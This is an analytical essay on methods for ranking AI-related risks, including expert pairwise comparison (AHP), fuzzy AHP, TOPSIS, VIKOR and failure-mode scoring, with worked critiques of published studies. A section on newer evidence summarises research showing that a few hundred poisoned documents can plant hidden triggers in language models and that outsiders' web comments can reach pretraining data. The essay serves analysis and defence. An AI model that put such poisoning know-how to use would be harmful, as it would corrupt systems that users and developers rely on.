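Eight specialists in cybersecurity and attacks on machine learning filled in an Excel questionnaire. In one question, they judged which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. That is a question of fact, but how much weight disclosure of information should get relative to denial of service depends on values, and a hospital and an online shop could reasonably answer differently. In the top-level comparisons, the experts had to weigh these two kinds of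 judgment against each other.

The file calculated the consistency ratio as each expert worked, and the team asked anyone who went over 0.10 to revise their answers. All eight experts ended below the limit at every level, although an expert in a hurry can change whichever answer clears the warning. The ratio also can't detect inconsistency in a category with only two parts, such as access and knowledge, because the expert makes only one comparison there.

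To measure agreement between the experts, Bitton and colleagues used Kendall's W, which compares the orders in which different people rank the same items. If m people rank n items, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 if everyone ranks the items in the same order and 0 if the rank totals are all equal. The panel's W was 0.75, and the team counts anything above 0.6 as strong agreement.

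W can be as high as 0.75 even when experts are evenly split over which item should come first. Suppose eight experts rank three items, and all of them put C last, but four put A first and four put B first. The rank totals are 12, 12 and 24, S is 96, and W is exactly 0.75. W also uses only the order of the items, so it doesn't distinguish between an expert who considers access slightly more important than impact and one who considers it nine times as important.

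### Whether the number of attributes shaped the weights

The category with 17 attributes got about half the weight, and the one with three got about a sixth. This may reflect splitting bias, in which a category tends to get more total weight when an analyst divides it into more parts. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) reports that earlier experiments pointed to such an effect. Experimenters have also found it in an AHP exercise on choosing a school, where it was strong enough to change the ranking.

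*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation. Its model assumes that people start by giving equal weight to every item in a group and then adjust too little. In a flat list of the 24 published attributes, equal weights would give the attacker model 71% of the total and impact 12.5%. In the hierarchy, the experts compared the four categories directly, so the starting point is 25% each. If they adjusted too little from there, the attacker model ended up with less weight than they wanted to give it. A long list of attributes could still have the opposite effect, by making its category seem more important than one with only three attributes.

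We can't tell from the published weights which effect was stronger. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen add that group averages don't describe the individuals in the group and tend towards equal weights. The Ben-Gurion and NEC figures are averages over eight people. A better test would give half the panel a version with only three or four attributes in the attacker model.

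Splitting bias may well have distorted the category weights, but it probably doesn't explain why poisoning ranked low. In the simplified calculation, impact has 26% of the combined weight of impact and the attacker model. If this rose to 50%, the evasion attack would still lead by 6.7 to 6.3, and poisoning would draw level only at about 61%. Poisoning that tampers without denying service would not overtake evasion at any weight, because it scores the same for harm and needs more access.

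### Why practitioners worried more about poisoning

A Microsoft team had found nearly the opposite order a year earlier. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations which one attack would affect them most. Ten named poisoning, six named model theft, and only two named adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice. The team suggests that the result may be explained by the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay in its interview.

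The two results are compatible. The Microsoft question was about the effect on the organisation, which is roughly the part of the score that the eight experts weighted at 0.171. It did not cover how easily an attacker could cause that effect. The respondents also did not know the field well, since only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, found that people who said they knew more about such attacks were also more concerned about them, and that evasion and poisoning both happen in practice.

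Bitton and colleagues also tried a second calculation, which multiplies impact by likelihood for a sample company network. The evasion attack needs nothing beyond the public prediction service. It gets a likelihood of about 0.6, an impact of 0.33 and so a risk of 0.2. The poisoning attack has twice the impact, at 0.66, but the attacker must first break into a web server and a database:

0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

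Without the first two factors, which represent the two break-ins, the risk of poisoning would be 0.23, slightly more than that of evasion. The impact score of 0.66 is doubtful, though, because it counts both tampering and denial of service, while the paper's description of this type of poisoning lists only tampering. With an impact of 0.33, poisoning would still be less risky than evasion even if the attacker did not need to break in.

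### Newer evidence on access

Whether poisoning requires a break-in depends on where the training data comes from. The sample network retrains its model every hour on data from the company's own store. Developers of large language models take much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Poisoning a model also seems to take less text than researchers had assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size, while 100 were too few. The largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and for them 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic, which took part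 in the work, limits the finding to simple triggers for low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a second kind of trigger, which switched the model's language.

That experiment placed the documents directly in the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an outsider's text gets there through public comments on web pages. They simulated each stage without posting any comments. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of the inserted text survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the quality and language filters. Multiplied together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13%. An outsider would therefore have to comment on a very large number of pages, but would not need access to the dataset.

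The effect on finished models was weaker. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, which shifted the models' preferences towards the favoured company. Later training to follow instructions, on unpoisoned text, removed much of the shift. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. No experiment here shows an outsider planting a harmful behaviour that survives in a large commercial model.

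Still, poisoning ranked lower in 2021 because of the access it required. If the attacker no longer needs to write to the raw, training and labelled data, which together weigh 0.100, the simplified score for poisoning rises from 6.8 to 8.3, just above the 8.1 for evasion, with the experts' weights unchanged. The low chance of getting through the filters would lower the score again, but it falls under complexity and performance, which the simplified version omits. The original order may still be right for a company that trains only on its own records, so a single ranking would not suit both kinds of system.

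### Ranking 24 risks for universities

*Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education*, a 2025 preprint, applies a hierarchy to 24 risks that universities face from generative AI. Its six "criteria" are areas of risk, not measures for comparing risks, such as severity or likelihood. Academic integrity has a weight of 29%, data protection and bias and discrimination have 19% each, misinformation and student disengagement have 12% each, and transparency and dependency has 8%. The abstract lists academic integrity and data protection as the top priorities and puts misinformation and disengagement in a second tier. Bias is in neither group, despite having the same weight as data protection, but according to the abstract it "remains structurally important".

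Grouping risks this way can change their order simply because the groups differ in size. If a group's weight is shared among its members, six risks in an area worth 29% get an average of 4.8% each, while a single risk in an area worth 8% gets the full 8%. Dividing an area into more risks therefore lowers each one's ranking, even if splitting bias raises the area's total weight.

The abstract also doesn't say who made the pairwise comparisons that produced the weights, and it mentions no panel. It describes a search that screened about 200 records and kept 29 sources, which informed the criteria, the risks and the severity scales. Published sources can show that a risk exists and perhaps how common it is, but they rarely state that academic integrity matters, say, three times as much as misinformation, so somebody had to choose those numbers. The reported consistency ratios are at most 0.10,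 but one person working alone can easily meet that limit. The preprint releases its comparison matrices, so a university could replace the numbers with those of its own staff and students and see whether academic integrity still ranks first.

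## Fuzzy pairwise methods applied to self-driving vehicle risks

Ordinary AHP turns the word "strongly" into exactly 5, even if the expert could just as easily have meant 4 or 6. Fuzzy AHP replaces the 5 with a range. It builds on the fuzzy sets that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, in which a thing can belong to a category to some degree. Fuzzy AHP has become very popular. Chan, Sun and Chung (2019), in *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used instead of Analytic Hierarchy Process?*, counted 815 Google Scholar results for "fuzzy AHP" from 2006 and 4,600 from 2018.

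Mehrparvar, Majak and Karjust (2024), in *A comparative analysis of Fuzzy AHP and Fuzzy VIKOR methods*, ranked seven sources of risk for a self-driving shuttle developed at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, using fuzzy AHP and then a second method, VIKOR. Six experts had compared the seven sources two at a time for an earlier study of the shuttle, *Safety system assessment case study of automated vehicle shuttle* (Pikner, Sell and colleagues, 2022). The 2024 team calls these sources "criteria", but they are things that can go wrong, such as a sensor failure, and the experts compared them directly for importance.

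### From a word to three numbers

A triangular fuzzy number is a triple (l, m, u), giving the lowest plausible value, the most plausible and the highest. Every value x in between has a degree of membership from 0 to 1, which measures how well it fits the word:

μ(x) = (x − l) / (m − l) if x lies between l and m

μ(x) = (u − x) / (u − m) if x lies between m and u

*Dealing with the problem of null weights and scores in Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Lima-Junior and Carpinetti, 2019) uses a typical scale, on which Saaty's 3 becomes (1, 3, 5), 5 ("strongly") becomes (3, 5, 7) and 7 becomes (5, 7, 9). In (3, 5, 7), the value 5 has a membership of 1, 4 has 0.5 and 7 has 0. The reverse comparison is (1/7, 1/5, 1/3).

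The Tallinn team pooled the experts' answers by taking the lowest l, the average m and the highest u. Suppose five experts answer (3, 5, 7) and a sixth answers (1, 3, 5). The pooled judgment is (1, 4.67, 7), and the sixth expert alone has moved the lower end from 3 to 1. Adding an expert can widen the range but never narrow it, so a large panel tends to look less certain than a small one.

Averaging the triples in each row of the pooled matrix gives each item a fuzzy weight, which is also a triple (l, m, u). The last step, defuzzification, turns this weight into a single number, usually the centroid (balance point) of the triangle, which is (l + m + u) / 3. For (1, 4.67, 7), the centroid is 4.22.

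### TOPSIS and VIKOR

Both methods rank items by how far they fall short of an ideal. For risks, the "ideal" is an imaginary risk with the highest score on the list for every criterion, and the "anti-ideal" is one with the lowest.

TOPSIS first divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion, then multiplies it by the criterion's weight. It measures the straight-line distance from each risk to the ideal, D⁺, and to the anti-ideal, D⁻, and ranks by closeness:

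C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

A higher C means a higher priority. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used a fuzzy version to rank 20 factors that encourage ethical AI development.

VIKOR, which Serafim Opricovic introduced in 1998, combines two kinds of shortfall. Let dⱼ be a risk's shortfall on criterion j, from 0 for the highest score on the list to 1 for the lowest, and let wⱼ be the weight. Then

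S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

R = the largest single wⱼdⱼ

Q = v (S − Smin) / (Smax − Smin) + (1 − v) (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

S is the overall shortfall and R is the shortfall on the worst criterion. The analyst chooses v, usually 0.5, to set how much each counts toward Q. A lower Q means a higher priority. Including R makes the method less compensatory than a weighted sum, because a very low score on one criterion counts against a risk in both S and R.

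The following scores are invented. Severity has a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Weighted sum | TOPSIS closeness | VIKOR Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Sensor failure | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Bad weather | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The weighted sum and TOPSIS put the cyberattack first, while VIKOR puts sensor failure first. The cyberattack has the smaller overall shortfall, 0.40 against 0.475, but all of it is on likelihood, whereas the largest single shortfall for sensor failure is only 0.25. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.55 would put the cyberattack first in VIKOR too, so a setting that most analysts copy from earlier papers determines which risk ranks first. It's also doubtful that a risk list should reward balanced scores, as a catastrophic but unlikely attack doesn't deserve less attention just because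 its scores are uneven.

Both methods also measure each risk against the best and worst on the list, so adding or removing a risk can reverse the order of two others, as in the original form of AHP.

### The two rankings of the shuttle's risks

The Tallinn team had no separate severity or likelihood scores to put into VIKOR, so it used the pooled comparison matrix. It treated each source's comparisons with the other sources as if they were its scores on different criteria. Both rankings therefore come from the same judgments, and their agreement can't show that the experts were right.

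| Source of risk | Fuzzy AHP weight | Rank | VIKOR Q | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor system | 0.237 | 1 | 0.239 | 1 |
| Low-level cyber-physical system | 0.191 | 2 | 0.469 | 2 |
| Mechanical malfunction | 0.151 | 3 | 0.552 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.142 | 4 | 0.730 | 4 |
| Weather | 0.097 | 5 | 0.762 | 5 |
| Communication link | 0.092 | 6 | 0.902 | 7 |
| Mission computer and AI performance | 0.089 | 7 | 0.777 | 6 |

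Only the last two places differ. Pikner and colleagues, who combined fuzzy AHP with TOPSIS, had the same order as VIKOR.

VIKOR ranks the communication link last, below AI performance, because the link's overall shortfall is larger. The worst single shortfall (R), the measure that distinguishes VIKOR, doesn't explain the swap, because the two have the same published value, (0.36, 0.26, 0.23). Fuzzy AHP puts the link ahead by only 0.0025, and that lead depends on how the team converted fuzzy triples into single numbers.

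The published fuzzy weights are (0.37, 1.03, 2.64) for AI performance, (0.28, 0.99, 3.86) for the link and (0.50, 0.99, 2.29) for weather. The final weights match a calculation that divides the seven lower values by their own sum, does the same for the middle and upper values, and then averages the three shares. A source's lower value then counts as much as its upper value, although the lower values are only about a tenth as large. This favours weather, which has a fairly high lower value and the smallest upper value of all seven. Other reasonable calculations change the order:

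| Calculation | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published fuzzy AHP | Weather | Communication link | AI performance |
| Published VIKOR | Weather | AI performance | Communication link |
| Centroid of the published triples | Communication link | AI performance | Weather |
| Middle values only | AI performance | Tie: communication link and weather | Tie: communication link and weather |

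The first four sources keep their order in every row. The middle values are roughly what an analyst would use without fuzzy numbers, so for this shuttle the fuzzy calculation only rearranged three sources that the experts hardly distinguished. Readers can conclude that the shuttle's AI belongs in the bottom three, but little more about how much it matters. Even that depends on how the experts divided the blame between categories, since a failure to see a pedestrian may come from a bad sensor or bad software.

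The width of the ranges mostly reflects the pooling rule. In the 2024 calculation, all seven ranges include every value from 0.94 to 2.29, so on the ranges alone any source could be the most important. The 2022 calculation used the same six experts but gave much narrower ranges, which make the experts look far more certain. The sensor system's range, for example, was 1.83 to 2.50 in 2022 and 0.94 to 6.57 in 2024. The 2022 ranges divide the sources into three groups that don't overlap: sensors and the low-level system, then mechanical faults and cybersecurity, then the other three.

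Four of the seven fuzzy VIKOR scores (Q) are also invalid, because a triangular fuzzy number must run from low to high. The sensor system's score, for example, is (0.55, 0.04, 0.12). The team seems to have applied the formula separately to the lower, middle and upper values, which amounts to averaging three ordinary VIKOR scores. The middle values of R all round to 0.26, but the formula stretches their tiny differences to fill the whole scale from 0 to 1. This adds 0.50 to the low-level system's middle score and almost nothing to the sensors'. Without it, the sensors would still come first, but with a score of 0.24 against 0.30 for the runner-up, instead of 0.24 against 0.47. Mehrparvar and colleagues do warn that the values can be extremely close and need extra care.

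### More elaborate fuzzy sets

Some researchers replace the triangle with a pair of numbers, one for how far a statement holds (membership) and one for how far it fails (non-membership). In an intuitionistic fuzzy set, the two numbers can sum to at most 1. In a Pythagorean fuzzy set, this limit applies to the sum of their squares, and in a Fermatean fuzzy set, to the sum of their cubes. An expert could answer 0.9 and 0.6 only in the Fermatean version, because the cubes sum to 0.945 but the squares sum to 1.17. *AHP integrated TOPSIS and VIKOR methods with Pythagorean fuzzy sets* (Bakioglu and Atahan, 2021) applies the Pythagorean version to the risks of self-driving vehicles.

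In *A New Risk Assessment Method for Autonomous Vehicle Driving Systems*, Şimşek and Kirişçi (2023) moved to Fermatean fuzzy sets, with a range for membership and another for non-membership. They assign "high importance" a membership of 0.7 to 0.8 and a non-membership of 0.2 to 0.3. They argue that this gives experts more room to express doubt, but all nine words on their scale already satisfy the stricter Pythagorean condition, so the experts never use the extra room.

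Three experts compared six areas of concern. The table compares the published weights with those from ordinary AHP, which assigns 3, 5 and 7 to the same verbal ratings and takes the geometric mean of each row of the comparison matrix.

| Area | Fermatean fuzzy AHP | Ordinary AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| Problems of components | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Accidents | 0.147 | 0.147 |
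| Availability of required information | 0.140 | 0.147 |
| Traffic | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Social development | 0.059 | 0.035 |

The fuzzy method changes the order only by breaking the tie for third place between accidents and availability of information. Even that change is uncertain, because the study's weights before normalisation would instead put availability of information ahead of accidents, by 0.17 to 0.14. The tie comes from contradictory judgments in the published matrix, which rates each of the two as slightly more important than the other.

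The sub-criteria contain worse contradictions. Hacking and legislation are each rated as having "high importance" relative to the other. Saaty's consistency check assumes that reversing a comparison gives the reciprocal value, so these matrices should not have passed it. Şimşek and Kirişçi nevertheless report consistency ratios below 0.10 throughout, including one for traffic, which has only one sub-criterion and so nothing to compare. More elaborate fuzzy sets can't repair such errors and may make them harder to notice.

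The discussion also ranks some of ten specific risks, with cyberattacks as the deadliest and disruption and major disasters as the least dangerous. However, the published calculations cover only the criteria weights and don't score the ten risks. The results also lack the comparison with a conventional fuzzy method promised in the introduction.

Other lists of self-driving risks also produce different rankings. The top three in *Safety risk assessment of autonomous vehicles for sustainable transportation* (2025) are software failure, limited information on the technology and hardware malfunctions, while the Tallinn experts ranked cybersecurity only fourth. The lists and the panels differ, so nobody can attribute these disagreements to the type of fuzzy set. A study of plastic moulding machines, *Risk assessment based on a new decision-making approach with fermatean fuzzy sets*, combined the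 Fermatean version with TOPSIS. It also had each criterion judged only by people who knew about it, which seems more useful than either and doesn't require fuzzy numbers.

### Whether fuzzy numbers improve AHP

Saaty first criticized fuzzy AHP in *There is no mathematical validity for using fuzzy number crunching* (2006), then wrote a longer critique with Liem Tran, a specialist in fuzzy sets. In *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty and Tran (2007) argue that people who choose between 4, 5 and 6 are already expressing an imprecise judgment. Making the number fuzzy adds complexity, and no theorem shows that it brings the answer closer to the truth.

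Three tests compared ordinary AHP with fuzzy versions on questions with known answers. In the first, an audience of about 30 people compared seven drinks by how much of each Americans consume. Ordinary AHP gave shares that differed from the official statistics by a total of 0.042. The fuzzy version, which searched within a range around each judgment for a better set of numbers, differed by 0.104, although its numbers were more consistent (a consistency ratio of 0.017 against 0.022). In the second test, on the protein in seven foods, the group's judgments correctly put steak first, but the fuzzy calculation put fish first. In the third, one person compared the areas of five shapes very badly, and two fuzzy calculations made the total error slightly larger.

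These three examples show that fuzzy numbers can make a good answer worse while making it more consistent. They don't justify the broader conclusion that nobody should ever use fuzzy numbers in AHP, because they are few and cover only one of many fuzzy procedures, the search for more consistent judgments. The Tallinn team didn't use that procedure.

A more specific objection concerns the most popular procedure, extent analysis, which Chang (1996) proposed in *Applications of the extent analysis method on fuzzy AHP*. Lima-Junior and Carpinetti cite a survey of 190 publications in which 57% of the applications used it. The method adds up each row of the fuzzy matrix and divides by the total of all rows, which gives each item a triple. It then asks how possible it is that item 2 is at least as important as item 1:

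V = 1 if m₂ ≥ m₁

V = 0 if l₁ ≥ u₂

V = (l₁ − u₂) / [(m₂ − u₂) − (m₁ − l₁)] otherwise

An item's weight is its lowest V against any other item, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. If an item's range lies entirely below the range of even one other item, its V against that item is 0, and so is its weight. In an example from Lima-Junior and Carpinetti, the five criteria have the triples (0.16, 0.34, 0.70), (0.17, 0.39, 0.88), (0.04, 0.14, 0.38), (0.03, 0.08, 0.23) and (0.02, 0.03, 0.10). The final weights are 0.36, 0.40, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.00. The fifth weight is 0 because that criterion's highest value, 0.10, is below the first criterion's lowest, 0.16.

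The decision-maker in the example had rated the fifth criterion far below the first two but only slightly below the third and fourth, yet the method gave it no weight. If that criterion were reversibility in a ranking of AI risks, a permanent harm would score the same as an otherwise identical one that people could undo in a day. Wang, Luo and Hua (2008), in *On the extent analysis method for fuzzy AHP and its applications*, used numerical examples of this problem to argue that the method should not be used to derive priorities from a fuzzy comparison matrix. The problem arises because V measures how far two ranges overlap, which is a poor guide to the relative importance of the criteria.

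The evidence suggests that this problem is specific to one procedure, extent analysis. Lima-Junior and Carpinetti tested five variants on 12 problems with known weights. When the true weights were 0.7 and 0.3, extent analysis gave 1 and 0. A variant by Faran Ahmed and Kemal Kılıç, which takes the centroids of the triples instead of comparing their overlaps, gave 0.71 and 0.29. It produced no zero weights in any of the 12 problems and was the most accurate variant overall. The Tallinn study also averaged its triples, so it avoids the problem.

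Kèyù Zhü made a broader criticism in 2014, arguing that fuzzy AHP breaks the rule that the two directions of a comparison must be reciprocal, and that it lacks an accepted test of inconsistency. Michele Fedrizzi and Jana Krejčí replied a year later that this reasoning was "very poor" and did not come close to proving a fallacy. Chan and colleagues found the reply convincing. They also cite work by Krejčí's group maintaining that fuzzy numbers are necessary when the comparisons really are vague.

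Even if fuzzy AHP is free of fallacies, it may not be worth the extra work. Chan and colleagues compared ordinary and fuzzy AHP on every acceptably consistent set of answers for three and four items. When they widened each answer by 0.5 in both directions, the weights changed by a total of more than 0.05 in only 0.2% of the three-item cases and 1.7% of the four-item cases. Widening by 0.9 raised these figures to 30% and 43%, but at least 65% of the rankings stayed the same. Changes were most likely when the experts had rated several items as equal. Chan and colleagues conclude that ordinary AHP is generally preferable. But a "strongly" of (3, 5, 7) is more than twice as wide as their widest range, and the pooled ranges in Tallinn are wider still, so fuzzy numbers may change more rankings in practice.

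When a fuzzy method changes a ranking, it may also make it worse. Ahmed and Kılıç (2024) found that ordinary AHP generally gave significantly better results than existing fuzzy methods in *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?*. Their finding is fairly persuasive because they devised the best of the variants above and still think the fuzzy approach may have some benefits worth investigating.

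The two sides come closest to agreeing about experts who are unsure. Saaty and Tran accept that a range can represent an uncertain judgment, but complain that users of fuzzy AHP never ask respondents how certain they are. The Tallinn and Istanbul studies both used a conversion table that assigned the same range to everyone who chose the same word, so an engineer who had tested the sensors and a colleague who was guessing would look equally sure. Asking each expert for a lowest, most likely and highest answer would fix this. The analyst could then carry those ranges through the calculation and report, for example, that AI performance ranks between fifth and seventh.

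## Failure mode scoring of AI procurement risks in the United Arab Emirates

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the weak points of a product or process before they cause harm. It began as a US military procedure, and aircraft and car makers were among its first users. A team lists the ways each part could fail (the "failure modes"), works out the effects, and scores each failure to decide which to deal with first. The usual score is the risk priority number:

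RPN = O × S × D

O is how often the failure occurs, S is its severity, and D is non-detection, which is high when nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000.

Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid (2023), in *Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process*, used failure mode scoring to rank the risks that public bodies in the United Arab Emirates face when buying AI systems. They then repeated the ranking with a fuzzy method based on if-then rules, rather than the fuzzy pairwise comparisons used for the Tallinn shuttle.

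### Eleven risks and their products

The team drew its risks from the literature and 40 interviews with practitioners, and a focus group confirmed the final list of 11. In an online survey, 22 public-sector experts scored each risk. The team discarded seven responses that were incomplete or did not seem serious, averaged the other 15, and multiplied each risk's three average scores. For privacy and security, this gives 8 × 8.1 × 5.3 = 343.

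| Risk | Occurrence | Severity | Non-detection | RPN | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 8.0 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 343 | 1 |
| Integration with existing systems | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 239 | 2 |
| Ethical | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 228 | 3 |
| System malfunction | 6.2 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 214 | 4 |
| Legal | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 203 | 5 |
| Miscommunication | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 202 | 6 |
| Lack of skills | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 173 | 7 |
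| Vendor | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 168 | 8 |
| Financial | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 165 | 9 |
| Time frame | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 165 | 9 |
| Environmental | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 144 | 11 |

Privacy ranks first by a wide margin, but the gaps between some of the other risks are tiny. If one of the 15 experts had scored the severity of legal risk one point lower, legal risk could have ranked below miscommunication.

The severity scale also fits some of these risks poorly, because its levels describe injuries, repairs and systems that stop working. Alshehhi and colleagues define ethical risk as possible reputational or moral harm, so experts had to rate that harm as a degree of breakdown. The top two severity levels differ partly in whether the harm comes with a warning, which overlaps with non-detection.

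### From scores to a fuzzy RPN

The fuzzy method starts by turning each whole-number score into a triangular fuzzy number. System malfunction, for example, has an occurrence score of 6.2. If each triangle extends to the next whole number on either side, 6.2 counts as a 6 to degree 0.8 and as a 7 to degree 0.2. Its severity score of 6.9 counts as a 6 to degree 0.1 and as a 7 to degree 0.9, and its non-detection score of 5 counts only as a 5.

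The next step applies 1,000 rules, one for every combination of three whole numbers. Each rule assigns its combination to one of ten classes, from "none" to "very high". The classes are fuzzy too. Membership in class 6, for example, peaks at 600 and falls to zero at 500 and 700.

The team combined the rules by Mamdani inference, in which a rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. The rule for an occurrence of 6, a severity of 7 and a non-detection of 5 applies to system malfunction with strength 0.8, because its three conditions have strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Three neighbouring rules also apply, with strengths of 0.2 or less. When several rules lead to the same class, the strongest one counts.

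Finally, the software cuts off each class's triangle at a height equal to the class's strength, overlays the resulting shapes, and finds the centre of gravity of the whole area. That point's position on the scale from 0 to 1,000 is the fuzzy RPN, which is 589 for system malfunction.

### What the rules seem to have been

The result depends on which class each rule assigns, but the text spells out only one rule, and does so inconsistently. The rule covers a risk that has an occurrence of 10 and a severity of 6 and is impossible to detect. Alshehhi and colleagues calculate 10 × 6 × 6 = 360, but an undetectable risk should score 10 on their scale, not 6. They first put 360 in class 9 ("high") and later in class 7 ("high medium"), but their table of classes places it between class 3 ("low") and class 4 ("high low").

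The published scores suggest a much simpler rule, which is to average the three scores and round down. Scores of 10, 6 and 6 average 7.33, giving class 7. Applying this rule to all 1,000 combinations, with the triangles described above, reproduces four of the 11 fuzzy scores exactly and the other seven to within four points. It also reproduces the full ranking, including the tie for last place.

| Risk | Average of the three scores | Rank by product | Published fuzzy RPN | Fuzzy rank | Reconstructed fuzzy RPN |
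|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 7.13 | 1 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Integration | 6.30 | 2 | 600 | 2 | 600 |
| System malfunction | 6.03 | 4 | 589 | 3 | 586 |
| Ethical | 6.13 | 3 | 578 | 4 | 575 |
| Miscommunication | 5.90 | 6 | 569 | 5 | 567 |
| Vendor | 5.57 | 8 | 532 | 6 | 536 |
| Legal | 5.90 | 5 | 531 | 7 | 533 |
| Financial | 5.57 | 9 | 522 | 8 | 525 |
| Lack of skills | 5.60 | 7 | 511 | 9 | 514 |
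| Time frame | 5.50 | 9 | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| Environmental | 5.33 | 11 | 500 | 10 | 500 |

Legal risk falls from fifth to seventh in the fuzzy order, vendor risk rises from eighth to sixth, and system malfunction rises from fourth to third. These changes seem to come from the rounding and from how close the scores are to whole numbers. Plain averages give the same order as the products, apart from ties, so they would not have caused these changes.

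Ethical risk, for example, has a higher average score than system malfunction. But the scores for system malfunction are close to 6, 7 and 5, which average exactly 6, so the rule that puts it in class 6 applies strongly. The scores for ethical risk are slightly further from whole numbers, so a rule that rounds down to class 5 has more influence on its result.

Vendor risk scores one point higher than legal risk for a similar reason, although its average is clearly lower. In the reconstruction, raising vendor risk's non-detection score from 4.6 to 4.7 lowers its fuzzy RPN by two points, so a risk that is harder to detect gets a lower priority. Alshehhi and colleagues state as a basic condition that the output should never fall when a score rises. They conclude that their model meets this condition from surface plots, on which a two-point dip would be hard to see.

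The method also doesn't represent disagreement among the experts. It uses only the average of the 15 experts' scores, so a 6 from every expert and a mix of 2s and 10s that averages 6 give the same result.

A larger set of rules can be even harder to interpret. In *An Analytical Framework for Evaluating Generative Intelligence Risks in Sustainable Construction*, Mohamed, Al-Mhdawi and colleagues had 80 construction experts rate 30 risks of generative AI and used 550 rules to combine the ratings on a dozen sub-criteria. For 21 of the 30 risks, including the top risk, human error, the final score equals the average rating on one sub-criterion, the availability of expertise, to two decimal places.

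### Whether the fuzzy order is more realistic

Alshehhi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy risk priority number gives a "realistic picture" of the ranking, because a focus group of public-sector experts saw the fuzzy ranking and mostly agreed with it. They do not mention showing the experts the ranking obtained by multiplying the scores. Both methods put privacy first, integration second, and environmental risk at or near the bottom, so experts who agreed with the fuzzy ranking might well have agreed with either. A fairer test would show experts both rankings without labels, or ask them to rank the risks before seeing either.

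The fuzzy numbers may look more realistic partly because they are larger. A score of 700 out of 1,000 sounds like a serious risk, whereas 343 sounds moderate. But the product of three scores out of 10 is nearly always much lower on its 1,000-point scale than their average is on the 10-point scale. Three scores of 7, for example, average 7 out of 10 but multiply to 343 out of 1,000.

### Multiplying ordinal scores

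The RPN also treats ordinal scores as quantities. Environmental risk scores 4 for occurrence and privacy risk scores 8, so the formula counts privacy risk as twice as frequent. On the study's scale, a 4 means a probability of 1 in 2,000 and an 8 means 1 in 20, which is a hundred times as high. The scale also describes a 4 as once a year and an 8 as once a week, a ratio of about 50.

Multiplication makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, as weight does. The UAE team averaged scores before multiplying them, and averaging also requires equal steps. Wheeler (2011) calls the product of three ordinal scores "nonsense squared" in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*.

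Wheeler also found that the 1,000 combinations of three whole-number scores give only 120 different products, and that up to 24 combinations share the same one. Fifteen combinations give 360, the product in the UAE team's sample rule. In the car industry's manual, one of these combinations represents a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately good chance of catching it at the design stage. Another represents a cosmetic flaw that is just as common but impossible to catch at that stage.

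Ties in a formula's scores are a problem only when the tied risks are far from equal. Even a perfect measure of expected harm would have ties, such as between a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on security risks in information technology, describes realistic scenarios that have the same product although the risks differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

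Wheeler's alternative avoids arithmetic. The team scores severity, occurrence and non-detection from 1 to 5 and writes the three scores in that order as a three-digit code. Sorting by the code ranks risks first by severity, then occurrence, then non-detection. Sorting the UAE averages in the same way puts system malfunction third and miscommunication fifth, as in the fuzzy order. But environmental risk rises from last place to seventh, and vendor risk drops to tenth.

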